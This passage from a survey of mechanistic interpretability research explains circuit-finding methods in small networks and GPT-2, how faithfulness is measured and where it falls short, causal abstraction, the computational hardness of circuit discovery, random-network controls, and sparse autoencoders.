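Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. They examined the values reaching the neurons in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. The values formed a filled disc, as averaging two points would produce, whereas the Clock requires a bare circle. They found the same shape in hundreds of newly trained networks. In networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the values formed a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

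If they are right, Nanda's formula for the output still holds, but the account of how attention helps combine the two angles needs correcting. Their proof assumes that the neurons follow a simple formula and that training treats a and b alike, and they checked these assumptions only on modular addition. Two networks also count as using the same algorithm when described in terms of approximate clues, but may not when described in terms of individual operations. Nearly three years after the first paper, researchers with complete access to networks this small were still revising their explanation of a middle step.

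### Turning an explanation into a proof

Explaining a share of the variance is a loose standard, as the Pizza algorithm shows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter one, using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The paper uses an easier task than modular addition. Its networks, which have one attention head and no MLP block, read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below, so the largest gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

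Anyone can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. Each extra number in the input makes this proof at least 64 times longer. An explanation shortens the proof by showing that many inputs need no separate check. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst order and so cover all the others. The proof must also assume that anything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

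Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof and ran them on 151 trained networks. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the unimportance of order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

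When they understood more of the network, they could write much shorter proofs. The parts they could not shorten tended to be parts they did not understand, such as exactly how the head copies a number. But the shorter proofs guaranteed less, because they relied on simplifications that are not quite true of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the simplification more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation on both simplicity and accuracy, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for mechanistic explanations, however they were found.

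The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%, far above what the shortest proofs could guarantee. Gross and colleagues attribute the gap to small leftover errors with no visible structure. These errors mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't explain the cancellation must assume that they add up in the worst way. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. If so, some of what a network does would have no compact explanation even with everything disclosed, though this is still speculation. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors rather than the worst case.

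### Studying mechanisms as they form

The three phases of grokking are an early result in the study of learning dynamics, which looks at how mechanisms form and change during training. To study this in language models, researchers rely on the training checkpoints released with models such as Pythia and OLMo.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found the same pattern across many language models, which first learn how common each word is and then increasingly match the frequencies of five-word sequences. After the first few dozen training steps, or slightly more in the smallest models, a few such simple measures explain at least half of the variation in the probabilities the models assign. Mechanisms are less stable than abilities. Barez and colleagues describe cases where an algorithm persisted while the components carrying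 it out changed, so an explanation of one checkpoint may be wrong about the next.

Restricted loss works only for a network that someone has already explained. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, needs no such explanation. It measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Consider all the parameter settings close to the trained ones whose loss is within a small amount ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

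ε^λ

and λ is the LLC. In the simplest case, each direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds ½ to λ, and each direction in which the parameters can move freely adds nothing. If a network had two parameters, u and v, and its loss were (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount would change nothing. Only one direction would be constrained, and λ would be ½ instead of 1. Researchers estimate λ for real networks by sampling nearby parameter settings and averaging how much the loss rises.

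In small transformers, changes in the LLC mark stages of learning. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues calculated the LLC separately for each attention head of a two-layer model. The curves for different kinds of head diverged during training, which led the researchers to a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent.

By 2026 researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores other models' answers). In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked whether such measurements agree with a circuit found by other means. They used interventions alone to identify 26 of the 144 heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-1B as a circuit for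 closing nested brackets. Removing the directions that track which brackets are open reduced accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random directions left it at about 60%.

The LLC estimates ranked the 144 components in much the same order as the damage from deleting each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match), but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. Across 154 checkpoints, Ji and colleagues also tracked a simpler measure of how steeply the loss curves around the parameters. It tended to change when a component's importance changed, but largely because both changed with a trend shared by the whole model. They also found that the usual sampling method moves each parameter by several times its own size, which is far enough to change the model's predictions. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore not describe the region immediately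 around the trained parameters.

An LLC curve can suggest when something formed and where to look for it, but it doesn't identify the computation. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence is still largely retrospective and nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

### The distance to current models

Olmo 3's larger version has about 140,000 times as many parameters as Nanda's network, and size is only one of the obstacles to explaining it as fully. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible input, they knew the right answer to each, and the mathematics that explains its method already existed. A language model has no complete list of inputs, and nobody has a formula to compare with most of what it does. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, which Nanda and colleagues say will probably have to be automated for larger models.

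Pythia-1B gives some idea of how quickly explanations become less complete. Matching brackets is about as simple as modular addition, but the model gets only 60% of closing brackets right. When Ji and colleagues kept only the parts of its components' outputs that their explanation covers, the model retained 76% of its average preference for the right bracket over a wrong one.

AI systems can now do some of the manual work. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the parameters of small networks and asked it to read, repair, verify or modify them, with no retraining and at most 50 runs of a network per task. It passed 83% of 1,461 tests, including all 448 in which the parameters alone determine the answer. Of the 243 tests it failed, 241 involved networks trained on data, and 228 of those tests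 also depended on how a network would behave on real data that Astra did not have. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on 30 of the hardest tests. All the networks in the benchmark were small, however.

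## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and whether such explanations are unique

The network that adds modulo 113 does only the task its makers chose. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a skill that a general language model had learned from ordinary text. They gave GPT-2 small, whose 117 million parameters OpenAI had published, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". An English speaker expects "Mary" next. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification.

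They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. To measure how strongly the model prefers the right name, they used the logit difference,

logit("Mary") − logit("John")

where the logits are the model's scores for the two names. A difference of zero makes the two names equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Over 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

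The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was 49%, since a sentence like this can also continue with "the" or "his". The logit difference compares only the two names, so an explanation of it has to cover the choice between Mary and John, but not why the model predicts a name at all.

### Patching one sentence

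Patching means replacing an internal activation with one from another input to see what changes in the output. On this sentence it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the activations. The grammar is the same, but neither Anna nor Peter is the obvious answer.
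3. Run the original sentence again, but give one attention head the output that it had on the second sentence.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means the head carried information about which name was where. A head that only tracks grammar contributes much the same to both sentences, so patching it changes little.

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding something to the residual stream that the final step uses, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with a variant they call path patching, which swaps in the other activation only along chosen routes. They first patched the routes from each head to the final scores that pass through no other head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that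 influenced those, and continued backwards towards the input words.

### The jobs of the heads

They identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Group | Where its heads look | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From "went" back to the first "John" | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
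| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | From the final "to" to the names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
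| Backup name mover heads | Varies | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

Jonas and Kording's false brightness detectors are a reason to distrust labels like these, but Wang and colleagues did not rely on matching activity alone. To check that the three name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at a name, early in the network, and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

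The four S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The position signal has the larger effect. When the researchers patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different, the logit difference fell almost as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large.

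If the circuit works by rejecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause the model to make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

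### What the circuit leaves out

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes what varies between them. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This comparison measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

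Faithfulness alone can be misleading. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads, which normally contribute little, took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Whatever the cause, an investigator who removes a part and sees no change cannot conclude that the part was doing nothing.

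A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. They did when the researchers chose heads at random or removed one group at a time. But a search that added heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible found sets whose removal left the two differing by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads was a worse explanation, because it was easier to prove incomplete, but it scored better on faithfulness. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's.

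The researchers also left out the MLP blocks. The model can still do the task when almost any one of them is removed, but it fails completely when all the blocks after the first are removed together. The researchers did not explain what the blocks do or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the positions they do, even though they could read and alter everything in a small model and had picked an unusually simple behaviour.

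The circuit has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because there are published circuits to compare with, and reports that the model answered 79.7% of the paper's prompts correctly. Because the circuit is well known, an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, when simply asked about the circuit, described the main groups of heads, though it credited Anthropic with work done at Redwood Research.

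### A score that depends on how parts are removed

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept Wang's circuit and changed the details of the test. All the alternatives they tried are reasonable, and they moved the score a long way:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to remove | Whole outputs of heads | Single connections between components | Much higher |
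| What to put in its place | An average over many sentences | The activation from one other sentence | Lower |
| Where to remove it | At positions specified by the circuit | At every position | Lower |
| How to average | Average the logit differences, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The choice in the last row can change the score a lot. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 out of 2.5, or 70%. Taking percentages first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100% even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt.

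Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested exactly those connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit behaves like the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. Other circuits have also scored far from a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, reports 3.48 for a circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for one in Google's Gemma.

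None of this refutes the roles that the table assigns to the heads. The evidence that name movers copy names, for instance, doesn't depend on the 87% figure. But that figure depends on the test as well as the circuit, and Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies that had each used a different test.

They argue that the method of removal partly defines the task. They showed this on tiny transformers that a program called Tracr builds from code, so the right answer is known. One of these transformers outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros breaks the transformer, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track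 of position counts as part of the task, and examining the network cannot settle that. Similarly, in GPT-2, replacing activations with averages preserves whatever makes the model predict a name, while replacing them with zeros destroys it.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to find one circuit. A computer could instead patch every connection in turn and keep those with a large effect, but GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections between its components, and larger models have far too many. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

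effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation's value on the original sentence, a′ is its value on the other sentence, m is the logit difference, and ∂m/∂a is the slope, or how fast m changes as a changes. The software that trains networks can calculate every slope in a single backward pass. The estimate is poor if the slope changes much between a and a′, so a refined version uses a technique called integrated gradients to average the slope over several points between them.

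Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods across four tasks and several models. They define faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, they measure this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and 1. A score of 0 is best. Some of the results are:

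| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Names, Llama 3.1 (8B) | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The quick estimates do far better than chance, even on a model about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from a later competition, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable.

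Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse on Qwen than the estimates that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that it measures the effect of removing each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The backup heads in GPT-2 are an example of this.

For one model in the benchmark, the researchers knew the true circuit because they had trained the model to contain it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the best method scored 0.81 and exact patching only 0.28. So a method can produce circuits that imitate a model's behaviour but include some wrong connections. Even a correct result is only a list of connections. An automatically discovered circuit for science questions doesn't come with the kind of explanation Wang and colleagues gave of what each group of heads does.

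### Many explanations of one network

If two different circuits reproduce the same behaviour, an investigator needs a reason to prefer one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals X.

Either A or B alone gives the right output every time, so both circuits are perfectly faithful. We can't choose between them by preferring the smaller one, because they are the same size and play identical roles. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas someone who thinks that only B matters would predict 0. Only the explanation that includes both parts passes every test of this kind.

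In this toy network, the right intervention to try is obvious. In a large network, a second route may operate only in certain contexts, and the paper describes finding the right interventions there as an open problem. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they happened to remove all the name movers at once.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can fit the same network. They trained networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In one tiny XOR network, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as an arrangement of logic gates, making more than 45,000 in all. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and searched the network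 for them, several different algorithms fitted perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

A hand-made example shows one way that such readings multiply. Let p be true if at least one of two inputs is true, and let q be true if both are. A final neuron that fires when p is true and q is false then computes XOR. It could equally well be described as firing when p and q differ, because the two descriptions disagree only when q is true and p is false, which cannot happen since p is true whenever q is.

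An investigator could force that case by setting p and q by hand, so more thorough tests would remove some of these ambiguities. Considering only the smallest circuits helps less, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible ones remained. Secrecy was not the cause, because Méloux and colleagues had complete access to networks with a handful of neurons. The field's usual standard for a correct explanation was too weak to select one.

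How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to predict or control a network, two different explanations can be equally good as long as both work reliably. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses, or whether it relies on a factor it isn't allowed to use, needs evidence that rules out the other explanations.

### Causal abstraction and the power of the map

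Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. Under it, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the carry in 17 + 25. In the schoolbook algorithm, 7 + 5 produces a carry of 1, and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32.

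The investigator now does the same to the network. While the network processes 17 + 25, the investigator replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, this is evidence that those activations hold the carry. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, the best method in the benchmark reached 65%, so the schoolbook algorithm is at most a partial description of how that model adds.

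The test requires a map that identifies which aspects of the activations correspond to the variable. The simplest map picks out individual neurons. Researchers more often use a linear map, which picks out directions in the space of activations, because they believe networks usually represent features as directions. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither restriction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that does a task meets the standard as a perfect abstraction of any network that does it. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one (the list may be infinite), that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can be set to produce any output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and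 that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself, which makes the network appear to follow it. The map can recover the input from the activations, then use the input to calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. When the investigator changes that variable, the map can translate the change into activations that make the network produce the required answer.

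A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia models and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% even on models whose parameters were still random and which therefore could not do the task.

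Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for a trained model, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This is a good practical argument for using them. But researchers have found some features that networks do not represent linearly, and a linear test can miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. This also makes progress harder to judge. In the 2025 competition, entrants used non-linear methods to locate variables substantially better, but such gains could reflect either a better understanding of the network or a map that does more of the computation itself.

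### How hard the search is

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, so nobody can find its smallest faithful circuit by trying them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied whether a faster method can exist, using multilayer perceptrons, which are networks without attention. They proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. A method that solved one of these versions in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the network would prove that P = NP, which means a vast family of other problems with no known method of this kind could also be solved that fast.

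Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that the computational obstacle to understanding a system's circuits would remain even if the other obstacles were removed and the researcher accepted an approximate answer.

A related result covers explanations that name inputs instead of circuits. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a loan network's decisions depend only on an applicant's income and debts. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking such a claim is coNP-complete for multilayer networks. Two applicants with the same income and debts but different decisions are enough to refute the claim, but a fast method that always confirms it when it is true would again imply that P = NP.

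These results all assume that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some versions stay hard even when a chosen feature of the network or circuit is small. Those results need a stronger assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which is also unproved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another common assumption, held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The NP-hardness results never relied on this hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. The hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation removes a main reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1] but does not disprove it. Researchers also can no longer cite the hypothesis to argue that an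 NP-hard problem must take exponential time.

Hardness results also concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every possible network, but the networks that companies train may be much easier than the worst ones. Attribution patching produces useful circuits quickly, with no guarantee that they are the smallest or the best. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently. Where the limits do apply, however, they apply to any investigator, including an AI system, and more disclosure does not remove them. Other theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour is infeasible to detect even with all the parameters.

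### Random networks as a control

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the photographs. A scan measures so many spots that some will match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers who study neural networks are making similar mistakes. Several of their methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random and which have learned nothing. The paper recommends running every analysis on such networks as well. If B is the number of random networks, the probability of doing as well by chance is at most about

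p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

and 20 random networks are enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to BERT, an older Google language model, to test whether its layers represent the sentiment of film reviews. The usual method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, which many researchers would have reported as a finding. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still passes on much of the information in the words it receives, and the probe can use that.

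Some findings hold up under this control. In a test of whether BERT represents parts of speech, the middle layers clearly beat the random copies. In a small Pythia model, the starting representations of place names already contained a fair amount of information about where the places are. Random layers blurred this information, while trained layers sharpened it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was well beyond chance. Wang's name movers are supported by the same kind of evidence, since the researchers compared these heads' copying with that of an average head.

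As the paper says, beating a random network is a low bar, because it doesn't rule out rival explanations that fit equally well. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which behaviour they are explaining, which interventions their explanation should predict and which kinds of explanation they considered. It also asks them to report the remaining error, how much the result changes with the choice of data and method, and, where several explanations fit, all of them rather than just one.

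Many of the fixes so far, such as limits on the power of probes, have been statistical controls that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is the paper's answer to the objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Some people care only whether an explanation is useful in practice, but a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no control. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses. The controls add little work, since most need no retraining and some need only a single extra run of the model.

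### Findings that others can check

A careful study may still be wrong, and journals do not always catch the error. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a small network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. A hospital or regulator that had read only one of the first two would have had no warning that its account was only partly right.

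Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed replications and criticisms to a published finding at any time. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines, much as biologists agreed on the minimum contents of a report on a gene-activity experiment. Auditors would then trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Barez and colleagues propose a complementary, common framework for evaluating any mechanistic claim on five dimensions.

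Lan and colleagues do not want their guidelines to be treated as proof that a study is correct, because a study can follow them and still be mistaken. Better records also can't make an ambiguous explanation unique, but they would make it easier to see what a number means. An entry for the indirect-object circuit, for example, could list the 87% together with how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads, the scores Miller and colleagues got by removing them differently, and the unexplained MLP blocks.

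## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

The circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 consists of attention heads, and they left the MLP blocks unexplained. Many neurons in MLP blocks are polysemantic. In a small language model that Anthropic trained for research, for example, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to break these neurons' activity into more readable parts with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both groups started from the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network's features overlap.

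### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent five features. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction, 72° from the next, like the spokes of a wheel.

To find out how strongly a feature is present, a later part of the network can take the dot product of the point and the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If feature 1 is present with strength 1 and the others are absent, its own reading is 1. Its two neighbours should read zero, but they read cos 72°, or about 0.31. This false signal is called interference. The readings for three cases are:

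| Features present | Reading for 1 | for 2 | for 3 | for 4 | for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When one feature is present, the network can remove the interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the rest. The rule also works when features 1 and 2 are present together, leaving 1.00 for each and nothing for the rest. It fails for features 1 and 3. Their directions add up to a point on the spoke for feature 2, so the network would detect feature 2, which is absent, and miss the two that are present. No other rule would help, because the two activations are exactly what feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.62.

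The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand, compared with 81% of inputs if each is present half the time. Most things a language model needs to represent, such as Arabic script or a particular bridge, are absent from almost all text, so the network can represent three extra features and makes only occasional mistakes.

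Larger networks also have much more room for features. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, enough that the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.04. A network can therefore have far more than 768 directions that barely interfere with one another, though the interference adds up when many features are active. Anthropic's earlier paper *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can learn to represent features with overlapping directions when the useful features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

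For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict that feature's token perfectly, but the other three tokens are equally likely whenever the neuron is off, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though no directions overlap.

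### The autoencoder's equations

If features do overlap in this way, an investigator who has only the activations needs to recover both the directions and the strength of each feature on each input. A sparse autoencoder learns to do this from a very large number of recorded activations. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the model while it processes one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates a strength for each feature i:

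fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The list eᵢ holds the parameters that detect the feature, bᵢ is an adjustable threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations as a sum of feature directions:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant starting point. Training adjusts all of these parameters to reduce the average of

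‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink it just by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ correspondingly long.

The five-feature network can illustrate what the encoder and decoder do. A good autoencoder for it would have five encoder lists equal to the five directions, each with a threshold of −0.31. Given feature 1 alone, the encoder would calculate strengths of 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If the decoder directions were 1.45 units long, the decoder would restore the original point, since 0.69 × 1.45 is about 1.

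Without the penalty, nothing in training would favour this answer. An autoencoder with more features than there are activations can rebuild the same point in many ways, most of which use many features at once. The penalty favours explanations with few active features, which are more likely to be correct if the real features are sparse. But it can still favour the wrong explanation. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the explanation with the lowest penalty is feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, because the correct one has a total strength of 2.

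Counting the active features would be a more natural penalty, but the count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so training has no slope to follow. Penalising strength instead has a side effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder assigns it s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2. The trained autoencoder therefore slightly underestimates every feature's strength. Later designs avoid this, for example by keeping only the k strongest features and setting the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that better scores for accuracy and sparsity have not reliably made autoencoders more useful for other tasks.

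### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer whose MLP block has 512 neurons. They called it in some sense the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of the neurons' activity, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Among tokens on which the feature is barely active, the share is only 25%, so its weak activations are much harder to interpret. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activity matches the feature most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English, so anyone who examined the neurons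 one at a time would have missed the feature.

The researchers also checked that the model uses the feature. When they removed it from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they fixed features at high values, the model produced text that matched the features' labels. These results are separate evidence for the labels because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on their effect on the output. An autoencoder trained on a second model, which had started from different random parameters, produced a very similar Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

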